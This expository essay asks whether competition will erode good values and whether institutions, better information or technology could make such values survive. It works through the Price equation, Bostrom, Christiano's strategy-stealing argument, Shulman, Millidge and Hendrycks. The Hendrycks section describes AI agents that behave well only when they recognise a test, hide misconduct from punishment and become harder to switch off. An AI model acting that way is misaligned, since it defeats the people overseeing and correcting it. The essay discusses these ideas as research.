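# Making good values competitive: can institutions and technology make desirable values survive selection?

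## What does it mean to make good values competitive?

Agents that compete for resources, such as people, firms, states or computer programs, hold different values. Some values help their holders grow, while others slow them down. Given enough time, the values that help growth take up a larger share of the world, whatever anyone thinks of them. That is a worry if the things people care about most, such as conscious wellbeing, care for the weak, honesty and the prevention of suffering, are among those that slow their holders down. "Good values" here means the values people would want to see survive. People disagree about which values those are, but the worry applies if even one of them slows its holders' growth.

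Making good values competitive means letting competition continue but changing what succeeds in it, so that an honest firm or a humane state does at least as well as its rivals. People who favor this approach prefer it to restraining the competition itself by forbidding some kinds of agent, capping growth or putting a single authority in charge. Reputation, mutual inspection, law, easier ways to reach agreements, defensive technology and the wishes of paying customers might all help.

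This report borrows the terms selection and fitness from biology. Selection is the process by which some kinds of agent, value or institution gain a larger share of the population or its resources. Fitness is the rate at which one of these kinds grows relative to its rivals in a given environment. An honest trader may be fit in a village where everyone knows her and unfit in a city of strangers. The strategy of making good values competitive relies on the fact that fitness depends on the environment. A value's fitness cost is the growth an agent gives up by acting on it.

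### Selection without genes

These definitions are not limited to genes. Values could also spread through the copying of digital minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considered "uploads", human minds scanned and run as software. An upload can duplicate itself almost at once, and the copy needs no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days or less. The copies would share the original's values. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his host discuss traits that might get a digital mind copied. These include economic productivity and a desire for more copies of oneself, to which Assadi adds skill at cyberattacks.

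Growth has the same effect more slowly, and Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. On the account he favours, farmers drew more calories from each patch of land than foragers did, their numbers rose faster, and they could then out-fight the foragers, even though farming brought more infectious disease and, in time, slavery. Farming could spread across the world without anyone preferring to live that way. He calls this kind of outcome an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen beforehand, though the agents at the end of the process may well like it. Assadi admits that no early farmers left written accounts of their lives, and he offers the story only as a plausible account of a very large change.

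Values also spread when people imitate those who seem successful, and when customers choose what to buy. A buyer who picks the cheaper of two services helps fund whatever principles, or lack of them, kept its price low. These channels can work against each other. In figures that Bostrom cites, the average Hutterite woman has nine children, while supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement have sworn to have none, so their movement can last only by recruiting people born to others.

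### The Price equation

One formula covers all of these channels. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived it for genetics and then generalised it. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language, on the ground that it holds for any mode of transmission, learning and culture included. Write z for the trait of interest, W for the number of successors an agent leaves (copies, children, recruits or units of capital), and a bar for an average over the population:

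Δz̄ = Cov(W, z) / W̄ + E(W Δz) / W̄

In words, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by mean fitness, plus a term for changes in the trait during transmission. The covariance measures whether agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The transmission term covers differences between agents and their successors, such as when children drop their parents' religion.

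The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. An agent's relative fitness w is its fitness divided by the mean, as in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*. If agent i makes up a share q of the population now, its successors will make up a share qw. The old average of the trait z is the sum of qz over all agents, and the new average is the sum of qw(z + Δz). Because relative fitness must average exactly 1, the new average minus the old equals the sum of the two terms.

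Suppose half the agents in a population refuse to deceive their customers (z = 1) and half do not refuse (z = 0), so that the average of z is the honest share. Honest agents have fitness 0.95 and the rest have 1.05, so mean fitness is 1. Successors always keep their predecessors' policy. The covariance between fitness and z is the average of their product, 0.475, minus the product of their averages, 0.5, which gives −0.025. The honest share therefore falls from 50% to 47.5% in one generation. If the two growth rates stay the same, it falls to about 27% after ten generations and below 1% after fifty, and for software a generation might last an afternoon.

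Price also showed that the covariance equals the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait (Gardner, 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). In the invented case, the slope is −0.1 and the variance is 0.25. Selection against honesty stops if the slope rises to zero, meaning that honesty no longer reduces fitness on balance. It also stops if everyone is honest, because the variance is then zero and there is nothing to select among. Making good values competitive means raising the slope until the covariance is zero or positive.

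Persuasion and education can also offset a modest fitness disadvantage, through the transmission term, for as long as people keep them up. If just under 5% of the deceivers' successors turned honest in each generation, and no honest agent's successors turned deceptive, the honest share would hold at 50% despite honest agents' lower growth.

The equation predicts nothing by itself. Gardner reports that critics led by van Veelen have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. His defence seems fair up to a point. The equation defines selection and separates it from everything else that changes an average, but it doesn't explain why honest agents score 0.95. A different law or better-informed customers might raise that score to 1.02.

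### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom argued that we can't assume evolution will keep producing better things just because it has produced minds and music so far. In both of his scenarios, civilisation keeps getting richer and more complex while what people value disappears from it.

Bostrom calls one scenario the Mindless Outsourcers. Engineers learn to isolate modules of uploaded minds and connect modules taken from different people. An upload that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module, and eventually an executive module that manages its goals and money. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves enjoy it, but they are slower and lose ground. The economy may end up consisting of immensely productive complexes of modules that have no experience at all, so nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom grants that modules might work best in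 bundles about the size of a human mind, which would leave a niche for minds like ours, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives, but the humour, love, games, art and friendship that people enjoy for their own sake disappear. These were adaptive in the human past, but in the future the fittest life might be unbroken drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

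Recent history looks nothing like this, which Bostrom explains by saying that humans are far out of equilibrium with their environment. Men could have many more descendants by donating regularly to sperm banks, for example, but hardly any do. Incomes have risen because the world economy has grown faster than the population, which grows slowly because people want few children and take years to raise them. Uploading would remove the biological limits on population growth. Even expanding into space at the speed of light would not provide resources fast enough, since the rate at which new resources come within reach rises only with the square of time, while a freely copying population grows exponentially. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi adds that technical progress must slow as it approaches physical limits, though he calls anything to do with digital minds speculative.

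Bostrom doubts that impressing others will be enough to preserve play, dancing and poetry. Peacocks' tails persist as signals of health that a weak bird cannot fake, and dancing and poetry may owe something to the same mechanism. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. An auditor who inspects a mind directly could also certify its qualities with less effort than any performance takes, just as lenders today look at bank statements rather than wristwatches. And many extravagant displays have little value in themselves. He mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of wealth.

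None of this shows that either future is likely, and Bostrom does not claim that it does. He concludes only that if competition leads to either future by default, waiting will not help.

### What losing would mean, and two ways to avoid it

Bostrom calls agents who keep consciousness and take an interest in things for their own sake "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Rivals might take everything from the eudaemonic agents until those agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

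The two outcomes can look very different to the agents themselves. In the invented population, suppose honest agents leave 1.9 successors each and deceivers 2.1. A thousand honest agents become more than 600,000 in ten generations, so each sees a thriving community, yet their share still falls from 50% to 27%, as before. Bostrom counts both outcomes as disasters, because the rivals use up space, matter and energy that could have gone to something worthwhile. A reader who cares mainly that good lives continue somewhere, and less about how much of the universe they fill, will find the dwindling share easier to accept. But Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property indefinitely from much larger neighbours.

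He allows only two remedies, one for each factor of the covariance. One is to remove the variance by preventing non-eudaemonic variants from arising. The other is to alter the slope by changing the fitness function, the rule that determines an agent's growth from its traits.

Bostrom thinks that prevention fails on its own. Error-correcting codes and repeated checks can make copies of a mind as exact as desired, but new kinds of character can also emerge when minds share modules, add capacities, grow up or meet new ideas, and nobody can foresee all the combinations. Only a society that banned all experiment and reorganisation could rule them out, and he considers such a society undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also upload, copy themselves freely and give up leisure if it helped them multiply, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical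 and ethical. Prevention can still help against specific harms, for instance through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

The remaining option is to change the fitness function. Law, custom and other people's attitudes already do much to determine who prospers, so Bostrom rejects the objection that intervening would prop up the weak. Which types are strong depends partly on how a society is arranged. Eudaemonic agents need only some niche in which they are the fittest, and the rest of the economy can be full of useful, mindless machinery that makes them richer. Bostrom proposes taxes and subsidies, and he thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top level, could apply them for long.

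He says little about transmission when he presents his two remedies. He discusses agents who switch camps mostly as a danger, since any drift away from eudaemonic values needs an equal flow back. That flow back could also be a tool, with persuasion as a real and fairly peaceful way to produce it. Whether persuasion counts as "changing the fitness function" is partly a matter of definition.

### Who works, and for whose sake

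The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a distinction that complicates the outsourcing story's quick move from mindless workers to a worthless world. He separates labour, the values directing it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents care about. In most people's working lives the three are closely connected, since people work for themselves and their families, but they don't have to be.

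If they do, unconscious labour need not be a catastrophe. The knitter in Bostrom's analogy falls behind because she insists on doing the work by hand. If she instead hired the same efficient modules as everyone else and spent part of the proceeds on knitting, her only disadvantage would be the resources she spent on it. Carlsmith expects biological human labour to become uncompetitive in almost every line of work once AI is advanced enough, but treats the fate of human values as a separate matter. AI agents might earn, bargain and fight on behalf of people who contribute only the goals.

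He is uneasy with this picture himself, and with reason. It depends on a person's values being transferable intact to a machine, and on people who no longer earn anything keeping the wealth and authority to direct those who do. Still, it narrows the problem, because proving that humans will lose as workers would not prove that what they care about will lose too.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Competition can also waste value when no one involved wants it wasted. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

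| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1, when each would have earned 3 if both cooperated.

Selection makes it worse. If payoffs are numbers of successors, and a population that is half cooperators and half defectors pairs off at random, cooperators average 1.5 successors and defectors 3. The cooperators' share therefore drops from a half to a third in one round. As defectors spread, the average payoff across the whole population also falls, from 2.25 to about 1.9 in the next round, and then continues towards 1.

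Changing the rules can reverse this. If an enforceable agreement takes more than 2 points from anyone who defects, cooperation becomes the better choice against either kind of opponent. Both players would sign it in advance. In Bostrom's example, a million people all want eudaemonic life to continue into the far future, but each can see that one contribution makes no difference and spends the money elsewhere, so eudaemonic life disappears.

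### When there is nobody to sign with

Carlsmith's other distinction is whether the winners would sign an agreement to limit the competition. In negative-sum competition, every participant ends up worse off than under some available agreement. Familiar examples are arms races, and another example is a race to settle the galaxy in which each side uses vast resources to arrive sooner, though all of them would rather go slowly. The parties may fail to agree or to trust one another, even though they would all prefer the same alternative.

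Good values may instead have an inherent disadvantage, one that remains even after everyone stops wasting resources by mistake. Carlsmith's extreme case is an agent with power-maximising values, which treat growth and the consumption of resources as ends in themselves. He calls such agents "locusts", a label he now regrets. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. An agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would agree to stop doing this, because it leaves less material for paperclips. The power-maximiser has no reason to agree, because by its own values it isn't wasting anything.

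If one player in the payoff table gets an extra 3 points of satisfaction each time it defects, it values mutual defection at 4 and mutual cooperation at 3, so it has no reason to accept a treaty offering mutual cooperation. A penalty would still deter it from defecting, but the penalty would have to exceed 5 points instead of 2, and others would have to impose it against the player's will.

Carlsmith chose power-maximisers, an unusual case, because bargaining with them fails so completely. More ordinary handicaps have the same structure. For example, an agent may refuse to lie, or have to protect frail human bodies, while its rival has no such constraint. All these cases count against what futurists call the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so gain as much influence for their size.

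*Meditations on Moloch* (Scott Alexander, 2014), the best-known popular statement of the whole worry, does not separate the two problems. Alexander took the name Moloch, a devouring god, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for the tendency of competition to destroy other values. In his account, people competing for one thing can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do so prosper and the others fail. Eventually everyone's relative standing is about what it was before, but everyone is worse off.

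That fits Alexander's example of countries that spend heavily on missiles none of them wants to use. It fits less well with his island of rats, where a sect abandons art to spend more time finding food and leaves more descendants than the artists do. Relative standing has changed there, because the artists' line has died out. A treaty would let all the governments in the first example cut their arsenals and be glad they did, but most of the surviving rats come from families that never missed art. Anyone who wanted to bring it back would have to overrule those rats or find a way to make composing help rats survive and reproduce.

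## Do good values have to cost anything in competition?

In the invented population, the honest agents grew more slowly than the deceivers only by assumption. Other values may be much less of a disadvantage. Someone who wants a galaxy full of happy lives and someone who wants a galaxy full of paperclips both need to acquire a galaxy first, and the best way to do that may be the same.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this thought into an argument about AI. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that AI systems with goals of their own control the other 1%. He hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes. His argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from game theory that here means humans can match whatever an AI rival with the same resources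 does to gain long-run influence. Humans don't have to copy or even observe the rival's strategy if their own AI plans as well as the rival's.

### The symmetry argument

Christiano relies on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* for the step from equal strategies to equal influence. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares.

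Suppose one of 100 players is an AI and the other 99 are humans. Each human adopts the AI's policy and makes any random choices independently. The players are now interchangeable, so each has an expected share of 1% of the total, and the humans together have 99%. If the AI side consists of several players acting together, the humans form teams of the same size that coordinate in the same way. The humans don't need to understand the environment better than the AI does, because the symmetry holds whatever the environment is.

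In general, Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected total, for any whole number k above 1. Coalitions that fall between these fractions may get less than their size suggests. Suppose five players each start with a dollar and choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group gives their dollar to the smaller group, which splits the money evenly. If two allies agree to choose different colours, the other three do best by splitting two and one, which leaves 60% of the players with only half the money, $2.50 of the $5.

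Minorities have no comparable guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which players pick from a long list of options and only those who picked the most popular option share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random option takes nearly all the winnings. Christiano sees the same asymmetry in alliances. Anyone can favour partners who share their values, but people whose values are widespread will find more partners. The argument is reassuring only if those with good values start with most of the resources.

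Taylor also notes that the majority must know something about its rivals' policies, and that sensible actions depend on circumstances. A company with no copper on its land can't copy a rival's copper mine by digging there. It would have to copy how the rival turns its position into resources, and Taylor leaves open how to define that.

Christiano adds that the influence humans gain should be flexible, meaning that they can decide later how to use it. Money, land and computing hardware are flexible, but a galaxy already converted into paperclips is not. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a settled goal doesn't need it, so it would have an advantage if resources committed to that goal were easier to gather than flexible ones. However, Christiano expects that both sides will usually want the same resources. An AI working for humans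 could copy a rival's investment strategy exactly and deposit the profits in a different bank account.

### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important, he thinks, is that engineers may learn to build powerful AI without learning to give it human values. If every powerful AI ends up with the goal of making paperclips, building one helps only people who value paperclips. Institutions pose a similar problem if large organisations work best when they pursue goals that are easy to measure. He thinks institutions are still much weaker than the people in them, and he is somewhat optimistic that the same principles will help align institutions and AI. Better technology could therefore fix both problems.

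Values also drift between generations, which Christiano calls the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century noble with detailed wishes for the future had no good way to act on them. Christiano worries less about this drift, partly because he is willing to trust his descendants' judgement. He also thinks machines may make most decisions within sixty years, which would make handing power to a new generation optional.

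Human bodies and minds are another weakness. An AI that serves a particular person has to keep that person alive and free from manipulation. An AI that only makes paperclips has no one to protect, so it can threaten to release a plague. Technology offers some protection, such as tightly controlled communication or, in extreme cases, storing people to revive them later. Christiano thinks storage would work but that most people would hate a world where it was necessary. He expects people to keep talking to each other despite the risk of manipulation. Simple ideologies may also spread more easily than subtle values, and he proposes no clear remedy for that.

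Other failures arise because the real world is not a unit-sum game, and players can destroy what they are dividing. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% can't usefully make the same threat. Reckless agents can also take gambles that cautious ones must refuse. Agents with simple, explicit goals might merge into one efficient coalition while humans argue about how to share the proceeds. Coordination could greatly reduce these problems. Christiano suggests that humans could divide joint gains fairly, vote on certain uses of them, or hold lotteries for control. He adds that a majority can often stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it, but he has no firm view on how serious the threats would be.

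People also want things besides long-run influence. If humans hold 99% of resources but devote only a tenth of them to the long run, while an AI with the other 1% devotes everything, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which a majority might recover by taxing savers. Moral limits on how to acquire resources, and rivals with power-maximising values, are harder to deal with. His remaining case concerns civilisations inside computer simulations, which he thinks could make the best strategy very strange without obviously favouring either side.

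Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. That seems generous, since several of the problems he lists have no known fix. In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that humans with aligned AI and 99% of resources would probably keep those resources, but wondered how the world would reach that position. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, suggested treating the assumption as a goal to achieve, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name.

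### Can an AI obey its users and still compete?

Dai also had a deeper objection. Christiano hopes to build "corrigible" AI, which roughly means AI that accepts correction and helps its users stay in control. Such an AI serves its users' present wishes, so their mistakes can hold it back. A rival AI that plans far ahead for a fixed goal doesn't have this limitation. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A human player may realise that the program is gaining a better position but not know how to respond. The player can keep up only by handing every move to another program that simply tries to win, and then the human is no longer making the decisions.

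Christiano replied that Dai read "present wishes" too narrowly. He means something closer to a request to make money and keep the user in control of it than to an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The AI would do what the user would want on reflection, even when the user can't understand the plan. If rivals are collecting resources that will prove more useful, the user would want the AI to collect them too, and it can look for them with the same planning methods the rivals use.

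Christiano's reply removes the contradiction, since an AI can plan far ahead while keeping its user in charge of the result. But the AI must judge correctly what control would mean to someone who can no longer check. Dai pointed out that an AI might learn that its user wants to stay in control and still misjudge what that user would conclude after reflection. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said that a failure to meet this requirement was the main way his approach would go wrong. The objection leads back to the alignment problem at the top of his list. Until someone solves that problem, good values put their holders at a disadvantage in competition, even if the values themselves don't slow anyone down.

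### How small costs add up

Christiano's one-time loss leaves humans with a smaller share, but the share then stays put. A recurring cost is more dangerous. Suppose rivals grow at a continuous rate g, and the holders of some value give up a fraction c of that growth. If R is the holders' size divided by their rivals' size, then after t years

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−cgt)

and R halves every ln 2/(cg) years. With growth of 5% a year and a cost of 1% of growth, the holders grow at 4.95%. The halving time is 0.693/0.0005, or about 1,390 years. If the economy doubles every year, g is ln 2 and the halving time is 100 years. The table gives the time it takes for the holders' relative size to halve at other costs and speeds.

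| Growth given up | Economy grows 5% a year | Economy doubles every year | Economy doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,900 years | 1,000 years | 83 years |
| 1% | 1,390 years | 100 years | 8.3 years |
| 10% | 139 years | 10 years | 10 months |

If the economy grows 5% a year, values that reduce their holders' growth rate by 1%, to 4.95%, shrink the holders' relative size by only about 4% over an 80-year human lifetime. In an economy of fast-copying software, the same 1% reduction could matter within a decade.

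All the entries for a 1% cost reflect the same amount of growth, because the holders' relative size halves each time their rivals double 100 times, however long that takes. At a cost of c, when rivals grow by a factor of G, the holders' relative size falls by a factor of G^c. If the two groups start equal and the rivals grow a trillion-fold, a 1% cost leaves the holders at 76% of their rivals' size, or 43% of the total. The loss stops if growth ends there because nothing is left to claim, but if growth never ends, any recurring cost above zero eventually shrinks the holders' share toward zero.

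Nobody knows what c will be for advanced AI, or even whether it will be positive. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that uncooperative AI systems will probably spread better than cooperative ones. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, models competition between the two in *Dynamical models of AI governability*, but treats the question as open.

### Expand first, spend later

An agent can avoid most of a recurring competitive disadvantage by reinvesting everything during the race, as its rivals do, and spending on what it values only afterward. Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) applies this idea to space settlement. In its scenario, "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with happy people, compete with "Locusts", who want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes at close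 to the highest speed physics allows. The Eudaimonians' probes also carry instructions to start producing happy lives after the expansion, or to obey orders that arrive later.

Those instructions weigh almost nothing. A probe already needs AI software, star maps and a vast library of technology, so Shulman supposes that the instructions might add one part in a billion to its stored data. The storage may itself be a small part of a craft made mostly of fuel, engines and machinery. He suggests that the instructions would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion overall. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the distance they might lose to random delays from meteorite impacts or uneven spacing between stars.

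The light-speed limit helps the Eudaimonians. Near that limit, burning much more fuel adds very little speed. Growth also stops being exponential, because the volume within reach rises only with the cube of time. If two civilisations spread in separate directions and one is 1% slower, the slower one always holds about 97% of its rival's volume (0.99 cubed), whereas under exponential growth its relative size would keep halving.

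If they start as neighbours, however, the faster one can go around the slower. Suppose they begin 10 light-years apart and each keeps whatever it reaches first. Ignoring the expansion of space, the slower side ends up enclosed in a bubble whose width is about 10 light-years divided by the fractional speed penalty. A penalty of one part in a million gives a bubble 10 million light-years across, and one part in a trillion gives 10 trillion light-years. In an endless universe, the faster side would still take almost everything beyond the bubble.

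Distant galaxies are receding too quickly for any probe to catch them, and Shulman estimates that the reachable ones lie within a few billion light-years. With his estimated penalty of one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians and their neighbours would split that region almost evenly, but a penalty of one part in a million would leave the Eudaimonians with a tiny fraction of it. When rivals start close together, the argument therefore works only if the penalty is well below one part in a billion, as Shulman's estimate of the payload implies.

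Even if they wait, the Eudaimonians would still waste resources during the race. They too would dismantle a solar system if doing so sped up their expansion enough to gain more resources than it used up. They would stop as unclaimed space ran out, since they have no reason to use up the last places they settle. The economist Robin Hanson accepted much of this in the comments, but warned that competing so hard for so long and then stopping takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human.

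However, some values can't wait until the galaxies are full, such as caring for people who are suffering now. Another commenter worried that the probes might suffer, or that holding captured systems might take everything those systems produced. Shulman thought that probes would have little room for computation and that the distances between stars would make attack difficult. He also expected people to prefer funding probes that would eventually create something they valued. Those answers make the plan more plausible, but they don't help with obligations that must be met during the race.

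### Keeping the same values through the race

The contrary view is that values always face competitive pressure, even among patient agents. An agent that defers its spending has to ensure that its future self, copies and successors will still want to spend on the same things. Checking this takes time and effort, and some values need less checking than others. An agent that is satisfied with powerful successors, whatever they care about, can adopt untested designs sooner and send out copies more freely.

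People already face this problem. Some donors give while young because they fear losing the desire to give later. Colonies have broken away from the countries that founded them, yet sometimes spread their founders' language and customs much further than a more cautious policy would have. Selection still favours some fidelity, because an agent that doesn't care at all about its successors' character passes on little of its own. But selection may not favour perfect fidelity if securing the last bit of certainty slows growth too much.

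Shulman, like Bostrom, relies on error-correcting codes to prevent copying mistakes. These codes work well for a fixed design on a journey of a few billion years, but less well when agents keep redesigning their own minds, because an exact copy of an old instruction may produce different behaviour in a new kind of mind.

Defenders of deferral reply that a highly intelligent agent could work out once how to pass on its values, then reuse the method with little effort. The loss would then resemble Christiano's one-time loss. But each more capable mind might be harder to check than the last, and the problem would return with every new design. If checking a successor used up 1% of growth each time, the patient agents' relative size would halve every 100 doublings. The same would happen to a paperclip-maker that insisted on successors that valued paperclips.

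## Does competition itself favour caring and cooperative agents?

So far, good values have appeared as a disadvantage to their holders, sometimes large and sometimes negligible, but they could also be an advantage. People who keep promises find partners more easily, and a village whose members help each other through bad harvests may outlast one whose members don't. In the Price equation, the slope relating such values to fitness would then already be positive, without anyone changing the rules.

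### Kindness as a product of competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes roughly this view. He doubts Alexander's picture, in which competition eventually destroys everything except growth, because competition in nature hasn't had that result. Plankton compete about as fiercely as any organism, in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so it can't excel at everything. And once a species becomes very common, other species gain more by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares it to politics, where weaker parties band together against whoever is about to win.

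Millidge thinks human values came from the same kind of competition. A group that cooperates beats individuals who fight each other, so traits that hold groups together spread. Affection leads animals to help companions who may help them later. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to punish. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas that parents and teachers can pass on, such as duty and charity, and eventually into political arrangements such as liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs work together. Many animals also show affection and play, so he doesn't think these drives are unique to humans. Societies of AIs might develop something similar for the same reasons.

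He also doubts that a break from competition protects good values. He argues that traits drift at random when the pressure eases, and that most random changes produce nothing anyone would want.

Cooperation evolves only under certain conditions, though, and Millidge is unsure whether AIs will meet them.

| Condition | Why cooperation needs it | What might differ for AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | An agent that nobody can punish has little reason to cooperate | Gaps in ability could become very large |
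| Gains from trade | If one side can gain only what the other loses, they have nothing to agree on | AIs with one fixed goal each may have less to trade than people, who want many things |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats must expect to meet their victims again, or people who have heard about them | AIs could remember every encounter for centuries |
| Communication | Large groups can't coordinate without it | AIs could exchange mental states directly, or even merge |
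| Limited computation | Agents adopt general rules because they can't work out every case | AIs might calculate exactly when cheating pays |

AIs could remember and communicate much better than people. Limited computation is the least obvious condition. Millidge sees a rule like "do not steal" as a summary of many calculations about what happens to thieves. An agent that could do each calculation afresh wouldn't need the rule. It might still find that it should cooperate every time, but it would have no values in the moral philosopher's sense. Perfect monitoring would have a similar effect, since many human values exist to deal with cheats and would lose their purpose if nobody could cheat. So even on this hopeful account, AIs could cooperate far more than humans do while caring about much less.

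### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from much the same theory and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. The paper begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs will probably meet all three, because armies, companies and private users will want different agents, developers will build new systems out of old ones, and buyers will adopt some systems more widely than others.

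Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mothers then mate again sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would therefore not last long.

Among AIs, he expects the pressure to come from the firms that use them. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. Even if the rival's agent rarely breaks the law, it can do so whenever crime is safe and profitable, so it earns more and other firms copy it. Firms will also remove human checks that slow their agents down. An agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to still be running years later. Once AIs design their own successors, people lose most of their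 remaining influence over what those successors are like.

Punishing bad behaviour may not help much, because flexible agents can hide it. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that predatory people usually restrain themselves when others might punish them, so they survive and pass on their tendencies. An AI that recognises a test could similarly behave well only while being tested, just as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. An AI might also come to believe that a dangerous plan is safe, and could then mislead everyone while reporting its beliefs honestly.

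None of this makes Hendrycks deny that cooperation evolves. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that failed to feed. But he thinks the usual causes of cooperation would work among AIs and leave humans out:

- Reciprocity, whether direct or through reputation, pays only while the other party has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and very capable AIs might have as little use for people.
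- Kin selection favours help for relatives. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads if the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of the two parties, exceeds the cost to the helper. An AI's closest relatives are other AIs.
- Group selection favours groups whose members make sacrifices for one another. A group of AIs gains from including humans only if the humans contribute something, and rivalry between groups tends to make them crueller to outsiders.
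- Moral reasoning protects people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI might decide that the same space and energy could support more happiness in machines.

He has more hope for well-designed incentives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperators join forces against exploiters.

Hendrycks's argument has some weak steps. His conclusion follows partly from his definition of selfishness, because whatever spreads has, by definition, increased its own propagation. He acknowledges that being useful to customers also helps an AI spread, so the question is whether the traits that spread will harm people. His historical evidence is that developers gave up transparent, rule-based programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue for neural networks that perform better but nobody fully understands.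 That shows competition can make people give up safety, but an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish.

The story of the two firms also assumes that customers and partners can't tell the agents apart. If they could, the agent that never breaks the law might benefit from having fewer options, by winning contracts that nobody would offer its rival.

### When others can see what an agent wants

Economists have studied this question with models in which people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many successors they leave. In these models, a love of fairness spreads only if people who have it end up with higher payoffs.

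In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that the outcome depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section illustrates why. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose almost everyone defects, people meet at random, and nobody can see anyone else's preferences. A rare newcomer who cooperates earns a payoff of 0 nearly every time, while the defectors earn 1, so cooperation dies out. A newcomer who hates defecting but defects anyway would survive, because a preference that never changes behaviour has no effect on fitness.

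Now suppose that preferences are visible and the newcomer likes to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate in return. It recognises defectors and defects against them, so it gets 1, as they do. When it meets its own kind, both cooperate and get 3. The newcomers never do worse than the defectors and sometimes do better, so they spread. Dekel and colleagues proved more generally that when preferences are fully visible, no inefficient outcome, such as mutual defection here, can be stable.

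Occasional recognition can be enough. Let each player have a one-in-ten chance of recognising the other's kind, independently of whether the other recognises them. Newcomers cooperate when they recognise one of their own, and defect otherwise. When two newcomers meet, each expects

0.01 × 3 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.29

which still beats the defectors' 1. But the recognition has to be accurate. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that if people receive only signals that are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable, however often the signals arrive. A strict Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which any player who changed course alone would lose by it, and mutual defection is one. A rare clear view of someone's motives can therefore do more for cooperation than a constant blurred one.

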